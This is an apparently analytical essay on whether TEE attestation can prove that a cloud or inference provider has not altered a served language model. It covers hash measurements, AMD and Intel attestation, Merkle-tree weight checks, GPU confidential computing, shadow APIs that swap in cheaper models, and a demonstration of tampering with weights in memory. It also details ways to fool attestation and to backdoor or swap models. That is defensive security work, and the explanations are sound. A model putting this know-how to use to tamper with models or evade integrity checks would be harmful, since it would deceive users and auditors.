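# Can Trusted Execution Environments Prove That a Cloud Provider Has Not Altered a Deployed Model?

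## The problem: a model running on someone else's machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a processor whose memory and execution the chip shields from the machine's owner and operating system. When software starts inside it, the chip computes a hash of that software (a short fingerprint) and signs the hash with a key that the machine's owner does not hold. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out machines with some version of this feature. Some researchers and companies argue that if the signed hash equals the expected one, the user has proof that the cloud provider has not changed the model or the software that serves it.

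A large language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and a program that combines them with the user's text to compute an answer. For large models, both are usually in a data centre. The user sends text to a web address and gets text back, but nothing in the returned text shows which weights produced it.

### Who is checking whom

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, names three parties to inference, the step in which a finished model answers a request. The model owner trained or adapted the model, the user sends the prompts, and the service provider supplies the computing. The guide divides service providers into companies that rent out machines and companies that sell a model's answers. These are best treated as two parties, an infrastructure provider and an inference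 provider, although one company can be both, as Amazon is with its Bedrock service. The chip vendor (AMD, Intel or NVIDIA) is a fifth party. It never handles a prompt, but it certifies the keys on which the check depends.

Suppose a laboratory rents machines from a cloud provider to run a secret model. The laboratory owns the weights and wrote the serving stack, meaning all the software and settings between a request and its answer. It therefore knows what should be running and can compute the expected hash itself. It doesn't trust the cloud provider, whose staff control the hardware and might copy or alter the weights.

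A user might instead buy answers from a company that runs an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. The user is then checking the inference provider and any cloud it rents from. The model owner's only role is to have published the weights, which lets outsiders hash them. But the provider wrote the serving stack, and the user has probably never seen it.

The same chip protects this user much less than it protects the laboratory. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the threats that a confidential virtual machine (a TEE that contains a whole virtual machine) guards against, including a host administrator who reads the memory and an attacker who copies unencrypted weights from a disk. The threats it does not guard against include a malicious software image from the model provider and an application that logs its own traffic. The laboratory can accept these gaps because it supplied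 the image. The user who buys answers needs somebody to examine the software that the hash identifies, because a provider can put malicious software into a TEE and the chip will still measure it correctly.

Real services often have more layers. OpenRouter, for example, forwards each request for a named model to one of the providers hosting that model. It advertises more than 600 models at more than 80 providers, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). A user of such a router may not know which company ran the model, let alone on which machine.

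### What "modified" can mean

People tend to picture a swapped model, but a provider can change the answers in many places:

- It can serve different weights under the advertised name: a smaller and cheaper model, or the right model after further training. It can also quantise the weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter and makes every number slightly wrong.
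- It can load an adapter, a small set of additional weights that steers the original ones. The file with the original weights stays identical to the last bit.
- It can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's text.
- It can change the sampler, the step that picks each next word from the model's probabilities, or cut the maximum length of an answer.
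- It can replace or misconfigure the inference engine, the program that does the arithmetic.
- It can put filters and gateways around the model. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, a proposal for signed records of API traffic, describes middleware that fills in default settings, rewrites prompts, inserts policy instructions and blacks out parts of the output.

Several of these changes are ordinary engineering. A filter that the provider has announced is part of the product, so Guan distinguishes rewriting that the client has agreed to from rewriting that nobody authorised. "Unmodified" therefore has to mean unmodified relative to a description that the provider and client share, and many commercial services have no such description in any detail.

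The reasons for altering a model also vary. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, assume a misbehaving or compromised cloud provider that may downgrade the service or build biases and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs) into the model. A provider may downgrade the service to save money, without any ill will towards the user. An engineer can also deploy the wrong version by mistake. Each of these would change a hash of the affected component, so comparing hashes does not require knowing the reason for the change. The reason does affect how much protection the user needs. Against accidents, a provider that publishes the hashes of its own files and checks them every morning provides most of the protection needed. A TEE is meant for cases where the provider, or someone who has broken into its systems, would lie about the hash.

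### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity and confidentiality get mixed up in this field. Integrity means that nobody changed the model, the software or the messages, while confidentiality means that nobody saw them without permission. TEE vendors sell both together, and most writing on TEEs for AI, including the Pattern Labs and Anthropic guide, is mainly about confidentiality.

A service can have model integrity without prompt confidentiality, or the reverse. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, notes that approved software in a TEE could return the correct answer and still write the prompt to a log that the host can read. A provider could also keep every prompt confidential but answer it with a quantised model instead of the original.

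Whether a provider has altered a model is a question of integrity, but evidence about confidentiality failures is still relevant because the chip's signature depends on a secret key. An attacker who reads that key out of the chip can sign a false statement about what is running, and the statement will pass verification wherever the key is accepted. A leaked prompt does not give an attacker this ability.

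### Evidence that services are not what they claim

The most direct evidence comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of what the paper calls shadow APIs. An API is an interface through which one program calls another. A shadow API resells access to a closed model such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5, often in countries where the model's owner does not offer it, without disclosing where it sends requests. The researchers first examined code that accompanied papers at two 2024 conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that called a language model API used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs, and for further addresses that appeared in the code they found. In total, they identified 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

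They then tested 24 endpoints (an endpoint is the address for one model at one service) at three popular services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which checks replies to crafted questions against the known response patterns of different models. Three more deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow services. The measured harmfulness of answers ranged from somewhat below the official figure to nearly twice that figure. A safety researcher who used such a service may have published results about a different model from the one they named.

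Zhang and colleagues caution that fingerprinting is probabilistic, so a match with a cheaper model supports the suspicion of a swap without proving it, and doesn't reveal intent. An unstable service can also give bad answers while running the right model. A gap of 47 points looks too large to come from rounding errors in the weights, though truncated or garbled replies might produce it. The sample is a more important limitation, because the researchers selected services that hide their upstream route and left out official cloud channels and OpenRouter. Individuals without a transparent identity operated 15 of the 17 services. The 46% figure is therefore not a rate of fraud among established cloud providers, for which the study has no figure.

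Recent evidence about better-known inference providers concerns how they handle data, not whether they alter models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, summarises an investigation by the security company Dragos, whose researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Every prompt contained a unique web link and a set of fake Amazon credentials for an empty account. If anyone later tried the credentials, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

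The Chinese version of the article, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports that at least three providers showed signs of a leak, and that all three learned of the break-in from the researchers. At one, the thieves had taken every test request from several short periods, and somebody tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some labelled "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts routinely after processing. Separately, the systems of one Chinese AI laboratory extracted links from more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those sent with a request for no data collection or zero retention. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, admitted that its security monitoring had saved links from forwarded requests and opened some of them.

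OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. Rašić interprets the affair as providers breaking their word and denies that it was a security breach. That interpretation fits the extracted links better than the thefts, in which the providers seem to have been victims. The distinction makes little difference to the user, because in both cases the label on the request did not match what happened to it.

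These findings show that a published policy is weak evidence of what a machine does, though not that a provider served the wrong model. According to the Chinese article, requests through an aggregator often pass through more than one forwarding company, and each can see the full prompt and answer. Such a company could also rewrite the answer, unless something ties it to the machine that produced it. OpenRouter is now examining network paths to find providers that may be passing requests on to third parties.

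Kang describes a TEE incident from the same month. Phala, one of the providers on OpenRouter's list of security announcements, disclosed that an attacker could read inference requests even though the TEE hardware was working as designed.

In an October 2026 demonstration, Eclypsium, which sells firmware and hardware protection, worked with NVIDIA to show how someone who controls the layers beneath a model can change it while it runs. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes those layers: software, firmware (the code built into hardware components), memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices. The easiest target is the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

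*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that researchers remotely altered a model's weights, and the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another scenario, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this attack.

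Both sides can be right. Eclypsium staged the attack, and nobody has reported a cloud provider doing this to a customer, but any integrity check has to address the problem Eclypsium describes. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's report on the "integrity gap" that opens when a privileged component alters weights, adapters or prompts in memory after the normal verification has finished. A provider could hash the weights on disk, find them unchanged, and then load them into memory that somebody else can write to. The protections NVIDIA refers to are meant to close that gap, and a TEE is one way to provide them.

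### From a hash to an attestation report

A *hash* is the output of a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated one. Finding a different file with a given hash by trial and error would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same hundred-gigabyte file by comparing 64 characters, though this doesn't show whether the file is any good.

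A hash sent by the provider doesn't prove which model is running, because a provider running the wrong model can look up the hash of the right one and send that. The remedy is to have something outside the provider's control compute and sign the hash.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key *sk* and shares the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds if the signature came from *sk* and *m* is unchanged. Without *sk*, nobody should be able to produce a signature that passes. Showing that a particular person or chip holds *sk* requires further evidence.

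A *certificate* is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. A chip vendor can sign a certificate for the key of each chip it makes, so a user who already has the vendor's public key can check whether an unfamiliar key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip's hardware secret and the vendor's certificate are together called the *root of trust*, because the other checks depend on them.

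The *TEE*, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, has three properties: even the operating system's kernel cannot access its memory, debugging features that could monitor or alter execution are off, and it can produce signed evidence of the code it runs. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX provide these properties for whole virtual machines, and some NVIDIA GPUs, starting with the H100, have a similar feature. The cloud provider controls the *host*, which is everything on the machine outside the TEE, including the hypervisor (the program that runs and separates virtual machines) and the firmware settings.

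The *measurement* is the hash that the chip computes over what the host loads into the TEE at launch. The user compares it with a *reference value*, the expected hash, which must come from a source other than the running machine. The *attestation report* contains the measurement, the version of the chip's firmware, and a short field that the software inside the TEE can fill with any data. The chip signs the report with its *attestation key*, a private key that should never leave the hardware.

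To check a report, the user follows the certificate chain from the attestation key to the vendor, verifies the report's signature, and compares the measurement with the reference value. The measurement describes the software loaded at launch, and it stays accurate only if the chip keeps the host out of the TEE's memory and the measured software does not itself load anything new.

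## The argument from matching hashes

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, first tried to catch providers swapping models by looking only at the answers. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version, but the classifiers did about as well as guessing. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The researchers recommended TEEs as "a pathway towards provable model integrity".

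The strongest form of the argument is that a dishonest provider can tailor its answers to whoever is testing the model, but cannot do the same with a hash that the chip computes and signs. The chip hashes the software before it runs, and that software can check the hash of the weights before it loads them. A user who computes the same hash from files they have inspected then knows what is running, without having to trust the provider. The slowdown also looks tolerable. On one H100 GPU serving 64 requests at once, Cai and colleagues measured 943 tokens (word pieces) per second with the TEE and 971 without, although a single request alone ran about 15% slower with the TEE.

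Companies sell services on this basis. Cohere offers one that runs models inside TEEs, and in its documentation, *Remote Attestation*, the company promises that attestation turns "trust us" into "verify it yourself". Cai and colleagues make the more cautious claim that the user relies on the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider's honesty.

### How the chip builds the measurement

To start a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, the host hands its initial memory to a small security processor on the same chip, in pages of 4 kilobytes. The security processor keeps a running digest, which starts at zero. For each page it applies a rule from AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025):

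D_new = SHA-384(PAGE_INFO)

PAGE_INFO = D_old ‖ SHA-384(page contents) ‖ length ‖ page type ‖ permissions ‖ address

SHA-384 is related to SHA-256 and has a 48-byte output, and ‖ means "joined end to end". PAGE_INFO is a 112-byte record whose length field gives the size of the whole record. After the last page, the security processor finalizes the digest, which is then the measurement.

Each digest is an input to the next, so the result depends on every step of the launch. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, notes that loading the same pages in a different order, or at different addresses, gives a different measurement. Changing one byte also changes the measurement. The measured pages include the starting state of the virtual processors, which determines where execution begins.

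The chip leaves the contents of some pages out of the hash. One such page holds random keys that change with each launch, so hashing them would make the measurement unpredictable. The type and address of an unmeasured page still go into PAGE_INFO, so a host that relabels an ordinary page as unmeasured to hide code in it changes the measurement.

Intel's TDX divides the work between two kinds of register. According to Intel (2025), one register, MRTD, covers what the host loads while building the virtual machine. Four more, RTMR0 to RTMR3, record what happens afterwards. Sathyanarayanan and Xing (2025), in a patch for the Linux kernel, compare these four to the registers of a TPM, a security chip found in many ordinary computers. Software inside the virtual machine updates them by the rule

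new = SHA-384(old ‖ event)

where the event is itself a 48-byte hash, for example of a program about to start. Software can extend a register but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. If a malicious program has gone into the record, no later event will bring back the earlier value, short of breaking the hash. But the software has to make the record in the first place. If a component starts a program without extending the register, the register stays as it was. The run-time registers are therefore only as reliable as the software that writes to them, which is why the check has to begin with MRTD.

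### One changed kernel option

What a matching hash proves depends on what was hashed. In an early version of AMD's scheme, the chip measured the virtual machine's firmware, the program that starts first, but the host supplied the Linux kernel separately. A host could therefore boot a malicious kernel and the measurement would still be correct. *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, by Murik and Franke, describes a fix made by IBM engineers and others. The host must place a small table next to the firmware, containing the SHA-256 hashes of the kernel, the initial programs (the initrd) and the kernel command line, which sets the kernel's options. The chip measures the table together with the firmware, and the firmware checks each of the three items against the table before using it.

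*AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, Aleksander's guide for customers of the cloud provider Onidel, works through a real case with a 77-megabyte boot file. The file contains the kernel, the initrd and a 42-character command line. The command line ends in `ro`, which tells the kernel to open the main disk read-only at first. Aleksander computed an expected measurement of `9f04aac4…69bff1b3` on a separate computer, and the chip then reported the same value.

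Suppose the host changes `ro` to `rw`, so that the disk opens for writing:

1. The boot file differs in one letter, so its SHA-256 hash is now an unrelated number.
2. The host writes the new hash into the table. The memory page that holds the table has changed, and so has the SHA-384 hash of its contents.
3. That hash is part of PAGE_INFO, so the digest after this page is different.
4. Every later digest takes in the one before it. The remaining pages are identical to the originals, but the final measurement is no longer `9f04aac4…69bff1b3`.

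The host could instead leave the old hash in the table and supply the altered file. The measurement then matches, but the firmware doesn't start the file because its hash differs from the one in the table. If the host replaces the firmware with a version that skips this check, the measurement changes because it covers the firmware's pages.

Innocent changes also cause mismatches. virtee's *sev-snp-measure*, the open-source tool that Aleksander used to compute the expected value, requires the number and type of virtual processors as inputs because both alter the result. Onidel also sometimes updates its firmware, and gives customers at least three days' notice to recompute their hashes. A mismatch therefore shows that something differs from the expected launch, but the cause may only be an update that somebody forgot to record.

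### What the report contains and who signs it

Software inside the virtual machine requests a report over an encrypted channel to the security processor, so the host cannot alter the request. An AMD report is about a kilobyte long. The fields that matter most here are these:

| Field | Content | Use in the check |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | The final launch digest, 48 bytes | Compare with the reference value |
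| POLICY | Launch settings, including the debug flag | Confirm that debugging is off |
| REPORTED_TCB | Version numbers of the chip's firmware | Reject versions with known flaws |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes chosen by the software inside | Look for the user's random value |
| CHIP_ID | An identifier for the processor | Find the right certificate |
| SIGNATURE | A signature over the fields above | Verify with the chip's public key |

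The debug flag needs a separate check because it is part of POLICY, which is not an input to the launch digest. AMD provides debugging commands that let a host decrypt and re-encrypt a virtual machine's memory. If the flag is set, the host could load the correct software, obtain a matching measurement, and then edit the weights in memory.

On AMD machines, the security processor signs the report directly with a key specific to the chip and its firmware version. Intel uses two steps. The processor first authenticates the report with a secret that only it can use, so nobody on another machine can check the result. A small protected program called a quoting enclave then verifies the report locally and signs it with its own attestation key, which Intel's certificates cover. Because the enclave controls this key, it is part of the trusted computing base, the set of hardware and software that must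 work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

### Checking a report

For an AMD machine, the verification procedure that Asad and colleagues describe comes down to six checks:

1. Follow the certificate chain from AMD's root certificate to the chip's key, and make sure that AMD has not revoked the key. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.
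2. Verify the signature on the report.
3. Compare the firmware version with the oldest acceptable one.
4. Confirm that the debug flag is off.
5. Look in REPORT_DATA for a random value, or nonce, that the verifier has just sent. Without it, a provider could save a report from an honest machine and present it again later.
6. Compare the measurement with the reference value.

Passing the first two checks proves only that a genuine AMD chip signed the report. Anyone can rent such a chip and run any software on it.

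The last check is only as trustworthy as the reference value. Aleksander tells customers to compute that value in a trusted place, away from the machine under test. By default, a script from the cloud provider Verda instead runs inside the virtual machine, computes a hash from the firmware, kernel and initrd on the local disk, and prints a match if the chip reports the same hash. This is a useful test of whether the feature works, but it is weak protection against a dishonest host, because a malicious image could contain malicious files that would match, or an altered script.

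A laboratory can also sign the expected measurement before launch, so that the chip will not start a virtual machine whose measurement differs. Without this step, the laboratory learns of a wrong image only after the image has started running.

Most users will not do any of this by hand. On AMD machines, Cohere offers what is known as the *background-check* model. A program on the customer's side sends the nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks it against AMD's certificates and a published list of approved measurements. It uses a service run by NVIDIA to check the GPU's evidence. On Intel machines, Cohere offers the *passport* model. An outside service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the evidence and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes, which the customer's program then verifies.

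The passport is simpler for the user, who only has to check one signature and a short list of claims. But the user relies on the service to have applied the right rules, and on a token that may be minutes old. If Intel both made the chip and runs the service, the user trusts few if any additional companies, but the service is still more software that can fail. Intel offers evidence that the service runs unmodified in enclaves, but relying on that evidence also requires trusting Intel's hardware. Users who check the processor themselves don't need an outside service for that step. However, the program that does the checking for Cohere's customers bears Cohere's name, so a customer who installs it without examining it is still trusting Cohere.

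### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has seven premises:

1. Nobody can find two different sets of files with the same hash.
2. The reference value is the hash of the intended model and software.
3. The measurement covers everything that affects the output, apart from the user's request and random numbers.
4. The chip measures correctly and prevents any later change.
5. Only genuine chips hold attestation keys.
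6. The chip vendor is honest.
7. The user's request reaches the measured machine, and the answer comes back unaltered.

Suppose a report has passed all six checks. An honest vendor certifies only keys that belong to its chips, and nobody else holds those keys, so a genuine chip signed the report. Because that chip measures correctly, the measurement is the hash of what the host loaded. It equals the reference value, and no one can produce a second set of files with that hash, so the host loaded the intended model and software. Nothing has changed them since, nothing else affects the output, and the user's request went to this machine. The answer therefore came from the unmodified model.

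The reasoning is valid, so any objection has to be to a premise. The premise is that nobody can find two different files with the same hash, although such collisions must exist because there are more possible files than hashes. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2¹⁹² attempts for SHA-384 and about 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256, which the table of boot files uses. The SHA-256 figure is far lower than the 2²⁵⁶ attempts needed to match a given file, because the attacker can vary both files. A provider that writes its own software can do this. If it found a faster method than trial and error, it could publish a harmless version for inspection and run a harmful one with the same hash.

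If the reference value comes from the wrong program, a matching hash proves only that the wrong program is running. The measurement "is an identity, not a behavioural assertion", as Asad and colleagues put it, and a backdoored program has one too. Cohere addresses this by publishing its source code and making the build reproducible, so that outsiders can compile the code and check that they get the same hash. This works only if someone does the check. Outsiders cannot compute the hash of a secret model's weights. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one fixed hash. Users can then detect a later change to the model, but they have no independent evidence that the original was the model advertised.

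The launch measurement leaves out files that the machine reads from disk or downloads after it has started, and these usually include the model's weights. Unless the measured software checks the weights, a provider can swap the model without changing the hash. The attestation report would still be accurate, but a user who took the matching hash as proof that the model was unaltered would be wrong.

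The chip may also fail to keep the software unchanged after launch. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, points out that an attacker can corrupt a program's memory after launch without changing the launch measurement. A bug in the measured program is enough to allow this, even if the chip has no flaw. The paper proposes hashing every input that enters the protected program, so that the user can check the result against the inputs they meant to send. This added 0.47% overhead to training a small language model. But the verifier must know all the inputs, so the method cannot be used for a service whose users keep their prompts private from one another.

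The premises about the chip and its keys assume that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the hardware. SEV-SNP's threat model covers a malicious cloud provider running the hypervisor but, as Asad and colleagues explain, excludes such attacks. In current clouds, the same company typically runs the hypervisor and houses the machine, so an argument meant to remove the need to trust the provider still relies on trusting it not to tamper with the hardware.

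A stolen attestation key does the most damage, because a report signed with it can pass all six checks even when no TEE is running. The key can come from a different machine than the one serving the user. Researchers have extracted the secret used to derive these keys from one generation of AMD processors.

A dishonest vendor could do the same without stealing anything, by certifying a key kept outside any chip or by shipping firmware that reports false measurements. The user could not detect either from the report. Asad and colleagues describe the arrangement as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. That is a considerable improvement for a user who fears a careless or greedy cloud provider, but it helps much less if the user fears someone who can pressure the vendor.

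An attestation report describes only one machine, even if everything in it is true. A provider could keep one machine running the unaltered model to answer attestation requests and send users' prompts to a cheaper one, unless the user's connection is cryptographically tied to the machine that produced the report.

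## Tying the weights to the measurement, from disk to GPU

The launch measurement doesn't cover weights that the machine reads from disk later, so the measured software has to check them, and the user needs to know which weights it will accept. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside TEEs, published a tool for this called Modelwrap. It adds a hash of the weights to the launch data that the chip measures, and the Linux kernel then blocks any data that doesn't match the hash.

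### One hash for 140 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 GB. If the whole file has a single hash, a program has to read all 140 GB before it can trust any part. A *Merkle tree* lets the program check small pieces separately. Modelwrap cuts the data into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes) and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It packs these hashes into new 4 KB blocks, 128 to a block, hashes those blocks, and repeats the process until only one block is left. The hash of that last block is the *Merkle root*.

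For 140 GB, the numbers work out as follows:

| Level | Number of 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes, level 1 | 267,029 |
| Hashes, level 2 | 2,087 |
| Hashes, level 3 | 17 |
| Hashes, level 4 | 1 |

The four levels of hashes take up 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights, which agrees with the overhead Tinfoil measured. To check one block of weights, the kernel hashes it, compares the result with the hash stored one level up, hashes the block that holds that stored hash, and so on to the root. That takes five hashes over 20 KB of data. The tree can sit on the untrusted disk with the weights, because an altered tree would no longer hash to the right root.

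*dm-verity*, a feature of the Linux kernel, does this checking. When the inference engine reads part of the weights, dm-verity fetches the block, checks the hashes up to the root, and returns the data only if they all match. Otherwise the engine gets a read error. The engine needs no changes. Android phones have used the same method since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software.

To package an open model, Modelwrap downloads a fixed version from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. It verifies the files against the site's checksums, packs them into a read-only disk image with a standard layout, and computes the Merkle root. Anyone can repeat these steps and should get the same root. In Tinfoil's tests, building the image took about four minutes for GPT-OSS-120B (183 GB) and thirteen for Kimi K2 (554 GB).

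The Merkle root then goes on the kernel command line, which the measurement covers, as it did the `ro` option in the earlier example. If the host alters the weights on the disk, the first altered block causes a read error. Rebuilding the tree to fit the altered weights doesn't help, because the new tree has a different root. If the host also puts the new root on the command line, the weights load, but the measurement no longer matches the reference value.

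The root hash on the command line ties the weights to the measurement only if the initrd uses it to set up dm-verity and the engine loads its weights only from that disk. If the engine could also download a model from the network, the measurement could match while the engine ran a different model. Tinfoil's guarantee therefore depends on someone having read the measured software.

When Tinfoil read model files from a fast drive with nothing cached, verification made the read take about 80% longer. Linux 6.19 speeds up such reads by roughly 35%. The delay will hardly matter to a provider that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it might matter to one that switches models many times a day.

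### Other places to put the check

A provider could instead build the weights into the image that the virtual machine starts from. This gives the same guarantee, but every model needs its own image, whereas Modelwrap keeps one image and changes only the root. It is also impractical on some TEEs. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no permanent storage and can need several times the size of the image in memory, so they had to send the weights in after launch.

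Signing the model files is a weaker protection. A valid signature shows who published the files and that they were intact when somebody checked. But the host controls the disk, so it can return the genuine file to the program that verifies the signature and a different file to the engine later. Any program that hashes a file on an untrusted disk and then reads it again has the same weakness. A program can avoid this by copying the weights into protected memory, then hashing and loading that copy.

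The endpoint that Cai and colleagues built at Berkeley in 2025 checks the disk and the weights separately. A program in the measured initrd verifies the disk that holds the operating system and the inference program, then encrypts it. In their published example, the kernel command line includes a hash of the disk partition, so the measurement covers the disk much as in Modelwrap. The inference program, which must be open source so that users can examine it, then hashes the weights and confirms that a given model name always goes with the same hash.

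Hashing large files on a CPU is slow. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs say it takes several minutes for 100 GB and possibly tens of minutes for models approaching a terabyte. They propose computing the hashes on the GPU, which has thousands of processing units and much faster memory. They also want to prevent tampering after the CPU has checked the weights, when it sends them over a connection that an attacker might control.

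The paper's design removes that gap only if the GPU computes with the same copy that it hashed. The design also cannot prove to an outsider that the GPU hashed the weights correctly. The paper lists speed as available now and hardware attestation as something that must wait for newer Intel technology. Where the CPU and GPU already share an encrypted connection, checking the weights on the CPU leaves the host little opportunity to interfere, and GPU hashing mainly adds speed.

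### Weights that outsiders cannot see

Anyone can recompute the Merkle root of an open model, but only the owner can do so when the weights are secret. To everyone else, a stable root proves only that the model is the same each time. If the root changes, users cannot tell from the hash whether the provider changed the model to fix a fault or to cut costs.

Besides comparing hashes, the owner can use Modelwrap to encrypt the disk and give the decryption key only to a TEE that runs approved software, so a machine with the wrong software never receives usable weights. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE generates a new key pair and sends its attestation report, including the public key, to a key service. The service checks the report and encrypts the decryption key so that only this TEE can read it.

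A key service run by the cloud provider is convenient, but somebody who takes over the owner's cloud account could edit the access policy and decrypt everything. Encryption also does not reliably detect altered data, so the TEE must still check the weights against a hash.

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, link the hash of a secret model to a published test result. Their protocol has three steps:

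1. *Preparation.* The owner can send the encrypted model to a TEE, which quantises it and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
2. *Audit.* The owner and an auditor send the model and the tests, both encrypted, to a fresh TEE. The TEE hashes them, runs the tests, and publishes a signed statement in a public log. The statement links the model's hash, the tests' hash and the score.
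3. *Use.* Another TEE fetches the signed statements, hashes the model that the owner loads into it, and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. With each answer, it can sign a statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the owner never sees the test questions, which makes it harder to train the model on them. The user learns that the model answering now is the one that got a particular score. This is more useful than a bare hash, but how useful depends on the tests.

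The preparation step is the weakest part of the argument. It is needed because the full model may not fit into the TEE used for the audit, and it lets the owner run the full model while citing the score of the smaller, quantised version. The signed statement proves how the TEE made the smaller version, but not that the two versions behave alike. In the prototype, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 4 bits per weight inside the TEE, and 58.9% at 16 bits on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to context size as well as precision.

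The prototype was also slow, because Nitro Enclaves run on CPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The factor of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares the GPU with a CPU outside any enclave. Schnabl and colleagues think a production version on GPUs with TEEs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

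### From the processor to the GPU

Large models run on GPUs or similar accelerators, so the checked weights have to leave the CPU's protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an approach called bridging, in which an ordinary accelerator is attached to the CPU's TEE and nothing else on the machine may use it. The data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and they warn that this "is not airtight". Someone with access to the connection could read the weights, or perhaps change them after the CPU had checked them.

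With native support, the accelerator has its own protected memory, keys and attestation report, and it receives data in encrypted form. In principle, such an accelerator could hold the only decryption key, so the CPU would pass on data it cannot read. NVIDIA's GPUs instead rely on drivers that run in a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so the guarantee needs both TEEs.

NVIDIA publishes few details of the GPU's side. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the system together by intercepting the drivers' traffic on an H100 and reading NVIDIA's patents. The start-up process goes roughly as follows:

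1. The GPU derives an attestation key from a secret that NVIDIA fused into it at manufacture and from hashes of its firmware.
2. The driver and a small processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. From this they derive 44 separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. A verifier program in the virtual machine follows the GPU's certificates to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It also compares the hashes in the GPU's signed report with NVIDIA's reference values.
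4. If everything agrees, the virtual machine can declare the GPU ready for work. To send weights, it encrypts them and places them in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host can also reach. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them into its protected memory.

The GPU's report covers firmware and settings but contains no hash of the model, so only the CPU's measurement links the model to the attestation. That measurement must also cover the program that verifies the GPU's report, because a virtual machine that skipped this check could send its weights to an unprotected GPU. Alternatively, the user can check the GPU's report directly, as Cohere's program does through NVIDIA's service. Either way, the check must establish that the report belongs to the GPU in this machine, since a genuine report could come from a GPU in another machine.

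Checking both reports need not slow each answer much. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source serving system that combines CPU and GPU attestation on Intel TDX and the H100. In tests with Llama-3 8B, the system itself added less than 10% to the GPU's computing time per request. Attestation, its slowest step, averaged a few milliseconds per request when many requests shared one result.

Gu and colleagues then examined what a malicious host could still see or change. Without protection, a host can read and write the GPU's control registers and memory. With protection on, 99.78% of the register fields they scanned returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned other values, and most of those have no public documentation. Commands to the GPU were encrypted, but the pointers marking the next command to read or write were not. A host could alter those pointers to repeat, reorder or omit commands,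 which could partly undermine the integrity of the computation.

Gu and colleagues did not report a way to alter the weights, but they rated the integrity of the weights' path to the GPU as unknown. That path runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software for GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. Outsiders can verify that NVIDIA approved the GPU's firmware, but they have no independent analysis of how the weights are protected on their way to the GPU.

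### Several GPUs and direct connections

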